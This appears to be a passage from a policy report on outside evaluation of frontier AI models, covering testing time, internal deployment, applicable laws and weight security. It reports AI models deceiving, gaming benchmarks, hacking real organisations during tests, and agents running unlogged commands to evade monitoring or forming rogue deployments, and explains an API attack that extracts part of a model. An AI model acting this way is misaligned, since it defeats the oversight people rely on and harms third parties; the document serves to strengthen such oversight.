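| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
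| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| | | AI Security Institute | None |

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the period the Code gives as an example. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, METR ran only three tests and based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Such information can save an evaluator time, but it meant METR relied heavily on figures it had not produced.

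The British institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although Anthropic had let it test Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently paused some external cyber evaluations, but it is unclear whether that was the reason.

Earlier in 2025, METR had about a week each to evaluate Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, and three weeks for GPT-5. It received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July, 20 business days before OpenAI released the model.

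Some developers report longer periods. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said its longest period of outside access was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so their figures are hard to confirm.

Many developers do not disclose how long outside evaluators had before release, so the documented periods may not be typical. Some testers say their time is shrinking, in some cases from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

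### How many runs fit into a week

Rare behaviours take many runs to find. If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator therefore needs:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If the behaviour occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, *n* is 2,995. A run that gives the model a long programming task might take two hours. An evaluator who can do 20 runs at a time needs 150 batches, which take 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of running day and night. Design, debugging and analysis take additional time.

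| Time spent running | Runs completed | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **3 days** | 720 | 51% |
| **7 days** | 1,680 | 81% |
| **12.5 days** | 3,000 | 95% |
| **28 days (20 business days and weekends)** | 6,720 | 99.9% |

If a team with a week of access spends two days on setup and one on analysis, it has four days left for runs. It can complete 960 in that time, and its chance falls to 62 per cent.

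Measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes much longer than seeing it once. To estimate the rate to within 50 per cent of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 15,400 runs, which would take 64 days at the same speed.

Some behaviours are rarer still. Anthropic's staff gave Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from scenarios that tested whether it would take harmful actions, such as blackmail, to advance its goals. They saw two deceptive actions, both in the half of the runs that didn't use extended reasoning. If that is the true rate, an outside team with 3,000 runs without extended reasoning would have had about a 21 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

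### How rate limits shorten a period

A rate limit caps how much an evaluator can send to or receive from a model in a given time. If a limit reduces the evaluator in the example from 20 runs at a time to five, the 2,995 runs take about 1,200 hours, or 50 days. In four weeks the evaluator can complete 1,680 runs, as many as it could complete in one week at the original speed.

Axios reports that evaluators often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and reach its cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they give evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it sets no limits for evaluators.

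Both sides can cite the Code, which lists adapting rate limits as one way to bring out a model's full abilities and limiting output as a protection against theft of the weights. A developer can usually meet both aims by giving each evaluator a separate limit high enough for the agreed tests. The Commission can set a minimum throughput in its access decision, but a private evaluator has to negotiate one. The contract should state the number of parallel runs or tokens per hour, because four weeks of slow access may allow less testing than one week of fast access.

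Doing more runs at once can also make up for some lost time. With 100 runs at a time, the evaluator in the example would finish in 60 hours. But this extra speed doesn't help staff invent tests or interpret strange results.

### Delay and cost

Waiting four more weeks to release a model can lose a developer sales and give a rival the chance to release first. But outside testing delays a release only if it takes longer than the developer's other preparations. The Code also provides for the developer's own evaluation teams to have adequate time, so outsiders can work alongside them.

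A longer period also takes more of the developer's staff time, but it doesn't necessarily require more computing. The 2,995 runs use about 6,000 hours of model time whether the evaluators spread them over two weeks or four.

Evaluators have costs that more time would not reduce. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require his team to buy information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

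### A model that changes during testing

Charnock and colleagues object that a developer may change a model significantly during the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may test a version quite different from the one the public gets. SecureBio, for instance, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in the eight days it had.

Evaluators cannot simply add results from different versions. Suppose a team completes 1,500 runs on one checkpoint and 1,495 on the next without seeing any harm. That completes the 2,995 runs it planned, but the team had only a 78 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour in the newer checkpoint.

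The developer can solve this by freezing the final weights, filters and settings before the evaluation starts. This gives the clearest results but may cause the longest delay. If the evaluators find a serious problem, the developer will have to change the frozen version. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would discourage repairs, so it would be more sensible to repeat only the tests that the change could affect. If the developer adds a filter, evaluators need to try again to get past the safeguards, but the unfiltered model's capability scores stay the same. Further training can affect almost anything, so evaluators should repeat at least a sample of every test after it.

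Giving evaluators earlier checkpoints can reduce the delay. They could spend ten business days designing and debugging their tests on a checkpoint, then ten on the frozen version. The second period is about two calendar weeks, long enough for the 300 hours of run time in the example. Access during training would let them start even earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers both early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the final release candidates.

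When outside testers have seen only an early snapshot of a model, the developer can check whether their findings still apply to the released version. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 and found no significant differences between the snapshot and the released model in the areas it and the testers had studied. The testers had to rely on Anthropic's account of this. A short rerun of their own tests on the final version would have let them check it.

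Continued access after release lets evaluators finish longer studies. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer replaces it, so that other researchers can repeat the tests. Late results cannot inform the decision to release, but the developer of a closed model can still add a filter or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its main tests have to come before release.

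Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing periods and limited connections because access is voluntary and they have to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator in that position can still decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6. If it publishes one, it can state how many days of working access it had, how many runs it completed and which version it tested.

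## Access during training and internal use

Even a long evaluation before release may start after the developer has had the weights for months and its staff have begun using the model every day. Some models are never released to customers, so evaluators whose access depends on a planned release never get access to them.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies. Both have models far more powerful than those they have released, and both have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some people there want to reserve future models for internal deployment, or use only within the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

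### What can go wrong before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three dangers that testing a model just before release does little to prevent. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can take a model off the market or tell its staff to stop using it, but thieves can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

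The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a case of the third kind. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an "internal-only research model prototype" that the company did not intend to release. A law requiring testing before release would not have applied to it. The attack also began during safety testing, as Axios points out, so evaluators who test early need secure places to do it.

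Internal models also help to build their successors. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If the estimate is roughly right, evaluators who first see a model at release may be testing a model that has already done much of the work on its successor.

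### When each legal regime begins

Most of the AI Act's duties on models begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A developer that lets only its own staff use a model has not supplied it to anyone. The Act's separate term "putting into service" covers a company's own use of AI systems, but not of models.

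The definition of a general-purpose AI model is another obstacle. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. OpenAI's research prototype seems to fit that exclusion closely.

Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties may apply if either condition fails. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a public chatbot, or checks customers' conversations for abuse, the Commission could argue that this use is no longer purely internal. But the developer would have a reasonable defence, because a recital helps to interpret the Act's articles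 and cannot add duties to them.

The Commission has a better case for access if the internal model is a further-trained version of one already on the market, because under the Code's glossary, versions that together create a risk count as one model. This argument would not cover a new model trained from scratch. The Commission's warning to non-signatories about extra requests for access, which Kodama and Chen quote, also covers "the entire model lifecycle".

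The Code of Practice places more requirements on developers during training, but none that concern their dealings with outsiders. Signatories commit to running lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, based for example on training compute, elapsed time, who can use the model or what tools it has. They must also protect the weights against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Outside evaluators become involved only in the full risk assessment, which may not happen until shortly before release.

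California's SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it begins training a model above the computing threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law gives no outsider the means to check the company's conclusions. The duty to disclose how far third parties took part in testing applies only when a model is released, so it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company.

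Section 5(b) of the July FRONTIER Act text goes much further, extending all of a licensed verifier's assessment and monitoring duties to catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of frontier models. Since those duties determine what access the verifier gets, the verifier could demand access to a model that no customer will ever use. Ordinary compliance auditors would also benefit, because the House bill requires each framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally.

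The bill is less clear about training. Section 5(b) mentions only internal use and release, and the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce. A developer could argue that this excludes a half-trained checkpoint. The verifier could reply that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "development" and "storage", and that verifiers must consider development when they decide how often to report. The developer's argument would weaken anyway once its staff began using the checkpoint at work.

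| Regime | When it begins | Can an outsider examine an internal-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 92** | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Doubtful, unless its use supports a public product or affects people's rights |
| **Code of Practice** | Developer's own tests during training; outside evaluation before release | The Code does not promise it |
| **SB 53** | When the developer starts training | No; the state receives summaries |
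| **Illinois act** | Audits from 2028 | Probably records about its use; access to the model is doubtful |
| **FRONTIER Act (July text)** | Internal use, and arguably training | Yes, for licensed verifiers at the largest developers |

No law in force in the EU or these states clearly entitles an outsider to examine a model that is still in training or that only employees use. The FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would change that for internal use.

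### Checkpoints and records during training

Developers save checkpoints during a training run so that they can resume after a fault. Evaluators need only some of these. If a run will use 8 × 10²⁶ operations, evaluators could test the model at 10²⁶ and after each doubling, which gives four checkpoints including the last. Doubling makes sense because early progress is usually fast relative to the computing used. But reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, can change a model's behaviour quickly with relatively little computing, so evaluators would also want a checkpoint from before and after each stage of it.

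A series of checkpoints can help explain a good final result. Suppose an early checkpoint lies in 8 per cent of tests about sabotage and the finished model never does. Training may have made the model honest or taught it to recognise that kind of test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a similar reason to doubt the alignment scores that companies publish, which is that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

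Training records would help settle the question. Evaluators could search the training tasks for ones that resemble their tests and check which behaviour the grading software rewarded. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of an incident to be able to run classifiers over the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred. For a deeper investigation, it suggests removing parts of the data and training again to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining is much more expensive, and for a frontier model it would probably be practical only for a late stage of training or on a smaller copy.

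The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not examine this history. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and earlier incidents from training were out of scope (METR, 2026). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), an OpenAI employee had told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. The senator asked OpenAI to list them.

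### Tools, logs and staff during internal use

Much of the risk from internal use depends on what the company lets a model access and whether anyone reviews its actions, which evaluators cannot see through an API. For example, a model that can write code to disable a monitor is a minor threat if it has no access to the company's monitors, but a serious one if staff have given it an administrator's password and nobody reviews what it does. It would get the same score on an API test in both cases.

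METR's assessments divide the question into means, motive and opportunity. Evaluators can learn a good deal about means and something about motive by querying the model. To judge opportunity, they have to know what the company lets the model do and how well it monitors the model. API access can still be enough to answer narrower questions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days, using five tasks to study its research ability, and did not try to assess its alignment.

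To evaluate how a company uses a model internally, evaluators need the model with the same tools and permissions that employees give it. They can run the riskier tests in a copy of the company's systems, where a successful attack does no damage.

Evaluators also need activity logs, and a small random sample is rarely enough. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million sessions in a week, of which ten involve serious misbehaviour. An evaluator who reads 3,000 sessions at random has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing even one of the ten. If a classifier searches all million sessions and flags 1,000, including eight of the ten, the evaluator can find those eight by reading only the flagged sessions. To estimate how much misbehaviour the classifier misses, the evaluator can add known examples to the logs and count how many it flags.

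The logs may also be wrong. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, agents found ways to run a different command from the one recorded. They did this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. Evaluators therefore need records from the computers that executed the commands as well as the agents' transcripts.

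Interviews can provide information that neither kind of record contains. For example, an engineer may admit that the team approves an agent's requests without reading them, while the log shows only that a human approved each one.

### What outside reviews have seen and found

Several companies have voluntarily allowed reviews of their internal models. METR has published a series of such reviews since 2025, when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. For that review, Anthropic supplied unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

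In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and described how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

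The four companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information, and any participant could withdraw without the public being told why or even that it had taken part. A company with alarming results would have had good reason to withdraw. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

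Testing a company's monitoring can uncover weaknesses that questioning the model would not. In two exercises listed in METR's *Updates*, outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. A METR employee carried out the first, and someone from Redwood joined METR for the second. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. CAISI has also tested unreleased models, but testing a model's abilities differs from reviewing how a company uses it.

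Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate the value of deeper access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR also received extensive unpublished data for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two in the public report, but accepted in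 the private version that it might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference is small, but a reader of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers know they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

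### Developers' objections to earlier access

Internal models change constantly, so a review can be out of date before it appears. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July almost four months later, on 5 November, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in between. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months. This is a good argument against relying on occasional reviews, and it makes continuous access more useful. For the same reason, METR designed its pilot to assess companies at regular intervals.

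Earlier access also takes time from engineers who are busy with a training run. METR, for example, thanks company staff for their "substantial effort" on the pilot. The developer can keep training while a saved checkpoint is tested, although the tests need computing power that the run could have used. Delay becomes a serious problem only if the developer must wait for approval before continuing. A rule could let training go on during the tests and require a pause only if the results cross an agreed threshold.

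The risk to research secrets is harder to deal with. A rival could learn far more from training records than from a finished model's answers, because the records show how to build the next model. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR itself accepts that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. As with versions without safeguards, these are better reasons to limit what evaluators copy and publish than to deny them access.

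### Triggers and resident evaluators

If a legal right of access begins before a model's release, the law needs another event to trigger it. The simplest is training reaching a set amount of compute, because the developer plans compute in advance and can measure it. But compute is a crude guide to danger, and a late stage of training that adds little to the total may make a model much more capable.

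A capability trigger follows the risk more closely. For example, outside access could begin when a model can complete a week-long research task without help. But someone has to test for that capability first, and if only the developer does, the developer decides when outsiders get access. The disagreement over Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggests that honest experts can read the same evidence differently when a model is close to a threshold.

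A third trigger could be how the company uses the model. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. A law could also give evaluators access when a developer lets agents launch training runs or change security settings without a person's approval. This would cover a model that had gained new permissions without any change in its compute or test scores. The best rule would probably use the compute trigger to guarantee a first examination and the other two triggers to require further ones.

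Resident evaluators, who work at the company over a long period, reduce the need to define every trigger in advance. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

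Resident evaluators can notice a new model or permission without knowing what to ask for. They can also follow a model through training instead of reconstructing its history later. But they may become reluctant to embarrass the company's staff after sharing an office with them for months, and METR has described how its working relationships affected a much shorter exercise. Fixed terms and rotating the evaluators would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

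Anthropic chose to offer this access, and no law in force requires it to continue or requires its rivals to do the same. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* recommends that governments regulate internal deployment, and Fortune (2026) calls for a regulator that can compel companies to provide evidence after an incident. If Congress kept section 5(b) in the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to accept continuous assessment of their internal models, which a verifier could carry out with staff based at the developer. The Commission's study of embedded evaluators could lead to a similar arrangement in Europe, but the Commission would need a firmer legal basis for examining models that never reach the market.

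## Protecting the weights while evaluators work

Evaluators who use a developer's internal tools or read a model's activations work close to the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. A developer can therefore object to almost any request for deeper access by citing the risk of theft. The strength of that objection depends on what a thief could take through each kind of access and on where the evaluator works.

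### What could leak, and how

A stolen copy of the weights is the worst leak, because the developer cannot recall it. Other leaks do less damage or are easier to repair. A rival who learns a model's architecture, such as how many layers it has, gets a useful hint but no working model. A leaked jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes the safeguard. A thief with an evaluator's password can do whatever the evaluator could, until the developer cancels it.

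Hurel and colleagues drew up a list of seven risks after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier laboratories. The Google-supported project covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out regulators. Theft, in their scheme, includes distillation, in which someone trains a copy on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build a similar model. Manipulation means altering the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor. The other four are jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after its agreed end. The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk:

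| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Queries and answers** | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Internals, to read** | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| **Internals, to change** | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Settings** | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
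| **Training data** | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| **Evaluation results** | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| **Connected tools** | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| **Servers** | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access, not that the attack is likely, and the paper calls its ratings indicative. The row on reading internals combines weights with activations. Its theft rating is high because the weights could be copied directly, so a developer should not cite it as a reason to restrict an evaluator who would receive only activations.

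None of the paper's examples involves an evaluator stealing a closed model's weights. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model and the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer can avoid handing out copies by keeping the weights on its own servers.

Evaluators' login details can leak even when the weights are stored securely. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an evaluator who leaves login details in an unsecured repository, and an access key that someone accidentally posts publicly. Anyone who finds the key can use it without any hacking skill. Accounts that expire automatically and physical security keys reduce this risk cheaply, whatever the evaluator is testing.

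Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access overall, but their list of controls doesn't cover it. A developer can contain that risk by giving the evaluator a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers and deleting that copy afterwards. A backdoor in the copy would then never reach the public version.

### What an ordinary API gave away

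*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that limited access can expose part of a model. The researchers used only the interfaces that OpenAI and Google sold to customers.

Their target was the matrix, **W**, that turns a model's final activations into logits:

logits = **W** × final activations

The model's width, *h*, is its number of final activations. It is much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so an observer can work it out from the logits. In a toy model with two final activations and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt produces five logits. Once an observer has two sets of logits that aren't multiples of each other, every later set is a mixture of those two. The researchers found *h* by collecting sets of logits until each new one was a mixture of earlier ones. They then used a standard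 decomposition of the same data to recover **W**, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

The commercial interfaces returned scores for only the few most likely tokens. But they also let customers raise the score of any token, and the researchers used this setting to work out the other scores. They spent under $20 to recover the whole matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They measured the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance. Both companies then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

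The matrix is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, a public model on which the researchers also tested the method, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the matrix.

The study therefore justifies some care with logits, but it is poor evidence that an evaluator could use them to steal a frontier model. A developer can supply log-probabilities for the evaluator's own text without letting the evaluator adjust scores, and can limit how many scores the evaluator collects for any one prompt. Adding random noise to the logits would hinder the attack, but it could distort an estimate of how often a rare harmful answer occurs. The developer also knows who its evaluators are and has a contract with them, which makes misuse easier to trace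 than it would be among thousands of customers.

### Where evaluators can do the work

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | What leaves the developer's control | Main costs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled API** | Whatever the interface supports, from queries to steering and fine-tuning | Results | Building the interface and reviewing requests | Results reveal too much; the developer sees the tests |
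| **On-site work** | Use staff tools, read documents, question employees | Approved notes, and what evaluators remember | Screening, supervision and travel | A dishonest visitor; tests run on the host's machines |
| **Secure enclave** | Run code that both sides have approved | Encrypted weights during the test, then the agreed results | Legal agreements and code review | Flaws in the chip or software; a verifier with a stake in the result |
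| **Government facility** | Use secret test material and, with a copy of the weights, run any analysis | Possibly a full copy of the weights | Guards, vetted staff and computing power | Spies or dishonest staff at the facility |

With a controlled API, the developer can limit how much data leaves its servers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. If an evaluator could download one gigabyte a day, copying them would take almost three years, even if a flaw exposed them completely. The same limit could also obstruct honest work, because a transcript of 1,000 tokens produces about 1.3 gigabytes of activations in a model with 80 layers of 8,192 activations, at two bytes each. The evaluator would do better to run a probe on the developer's servers and download only its scores, which take up a few kilobytes.

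The evaluator still has to trust the developer to run the right model and return the true results. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. This would reveal a swap during the evaluation, but the evaluator would need to check the fingerprint again at release to confirm that the public gets the same model.

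Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work because the developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data. But in March 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible", because AI has no international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy and governments may fear espionage by foreign inspectors. These are reasonable objections to compulsory inspections across borders, but they don't apply to visits that a company agrees to, such as those METR's staff have since made to Anthropic's offices.

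Other industries already supervise visitors in this way. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, rooms for reading documents, temporary accounts and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Even with these measures, an evaluator who learns one developer's training method will still know it when visiting a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An evaluation firm could go further and assign different people to competing developers, though few firms have enough specialists for this.

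A secure enclave works roughly as follows:

1. One side rents a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Both sides compare this with the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights, and the evaluator uploads the test questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with secret portions blacked out, and approves it. The enclave allows the hidden portions to use only listed operations that cannot send data out.
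5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side they have agreed on, and shuts down.

The first pilot, in 2024, involved Britain's institute and Anthropic. It used five rows of a biology dataset and GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public, so no secret weights were at risk. The 2026 pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a much better test because both sides had secrets to protect. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and staff at AVERI, an American auditing institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private prompts.

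However, the 2026 pilot relied heavily on trust in Google. It ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. AVERI accepted that it could not check all of the model's code, because some of it was proprietary and removing that part would have been too much work. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. A second cloud company and an independent verifier would make the next pilot more convincing.

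Scale is another difficulty. The pilot used a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the enclave would have to encrypt the traffic between them. The paper puts the extra computing at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilot. Legal work and code review took more effort than the hardware did.

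Government facilities, such as the classified ones where CAISI can test, are most useful when the test questions are secret. Keeping a copy of the weights there would give thieves a second place to attack, and a building that held several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. If the facility connects to the developer's servers instead, the weights stay on those servers but the secret questions have to leave the building, though an enclave could in principle protect both.

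A controlled API is a good default for most private evaluations, with on-site work for documents, logs and interviews. Enclaves are worth the extra effort when the evaluator must keep its questions hidden from the developer.

### The Code's security appendix and background checks

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to protect weights they have not released. Each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders. Appendix 4 of the safety chapter lists measures for meeting that goal. Developers should record where they store the weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, restrict entry to data centres and limit the output of any interface with access to them. The appendix also recommends enclaves where feasible. A developer may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

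One measure is background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. An evaluator who sends prompts through a well-protected API can't read or change the weights, so under the appendix a developer has little reason to demand a check. A resident evaluator with an employee's permissions might well be able to. Checks that begin only when the model is ready can use up testing time, so developers and evaluators should complete them in advance.

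The Commission's own experts come under different rules. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person has security protocols or access to them. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked for strict, verified requirements and for experts to delete what they hold when their contracts end. The final regulation holds the experts to Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which requires effective cybersecurity and the deletion of data they no longer need. The regulation does not mention background checks. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let developers impose their own security protocols on auditors.

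### The test that reached the real internet

Most of these precautions protect the developer from the evaluator, but in 2026 an evaluator's mistake harmed a third party. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during a security test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular, the testing firm, had failed to block the model's internet access. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

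Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also attacked real organisations while Irregular was testing the models with safeguards off, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the fullest account and attributes all the disclosures to one scenario. The model had to help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular invented a name for the company, but the name matched a real domain that Irregular's checks had missed. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and in nearly all runs the model used only those. In a handful of runs, models broke into the real site instead and extracted credentials.

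This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a small random sample of transcripts would probably have missed it. Ordinary monitoring software was little help, because it flags most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking exercise.

Irregular found no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or a leak of their data, so the weights were apparently safe. A confidentiality agreement would not have prevented the attack. The RUSI matrix would not have helped anyone predict it either, because it covers human actions but not misbehaviour by the model. Hurel and colleagues also assign technical controls to developers alone in every category they cover, but here the missing control was on the evaluator's side.

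Contracts and licences should therefore require evaluators themselves to block internet access unless a test needs it, recheck invented names before every run, and watch for traffic to any address outside the test network. Irregular says that some tests need a connection because real attackers use the internet. In those cases, the evaluator can allow a short list of sites and keep someone on hand to stop the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and these precautions would have been useful there too.

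The developers were also partly to blame. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), security specialist Katie Moussouris said she was surprised that the companies had not monitored their models in real time. Irregular also has little time to recheck the test environment, because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

### Who should keep the logs

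Anthropic needed transcripts of past tests to find these attacks. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving Irregular's environment.

Article 2(3) of the European Commission's regulation lets it require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of an evaluation. CCIA Europe objected to the draft version, which also covered removing logging measures. It argued that developers need logs to detect intrusions, and that switching off logging conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. It added that other regulators, such as data protection authorities, may require the same records.

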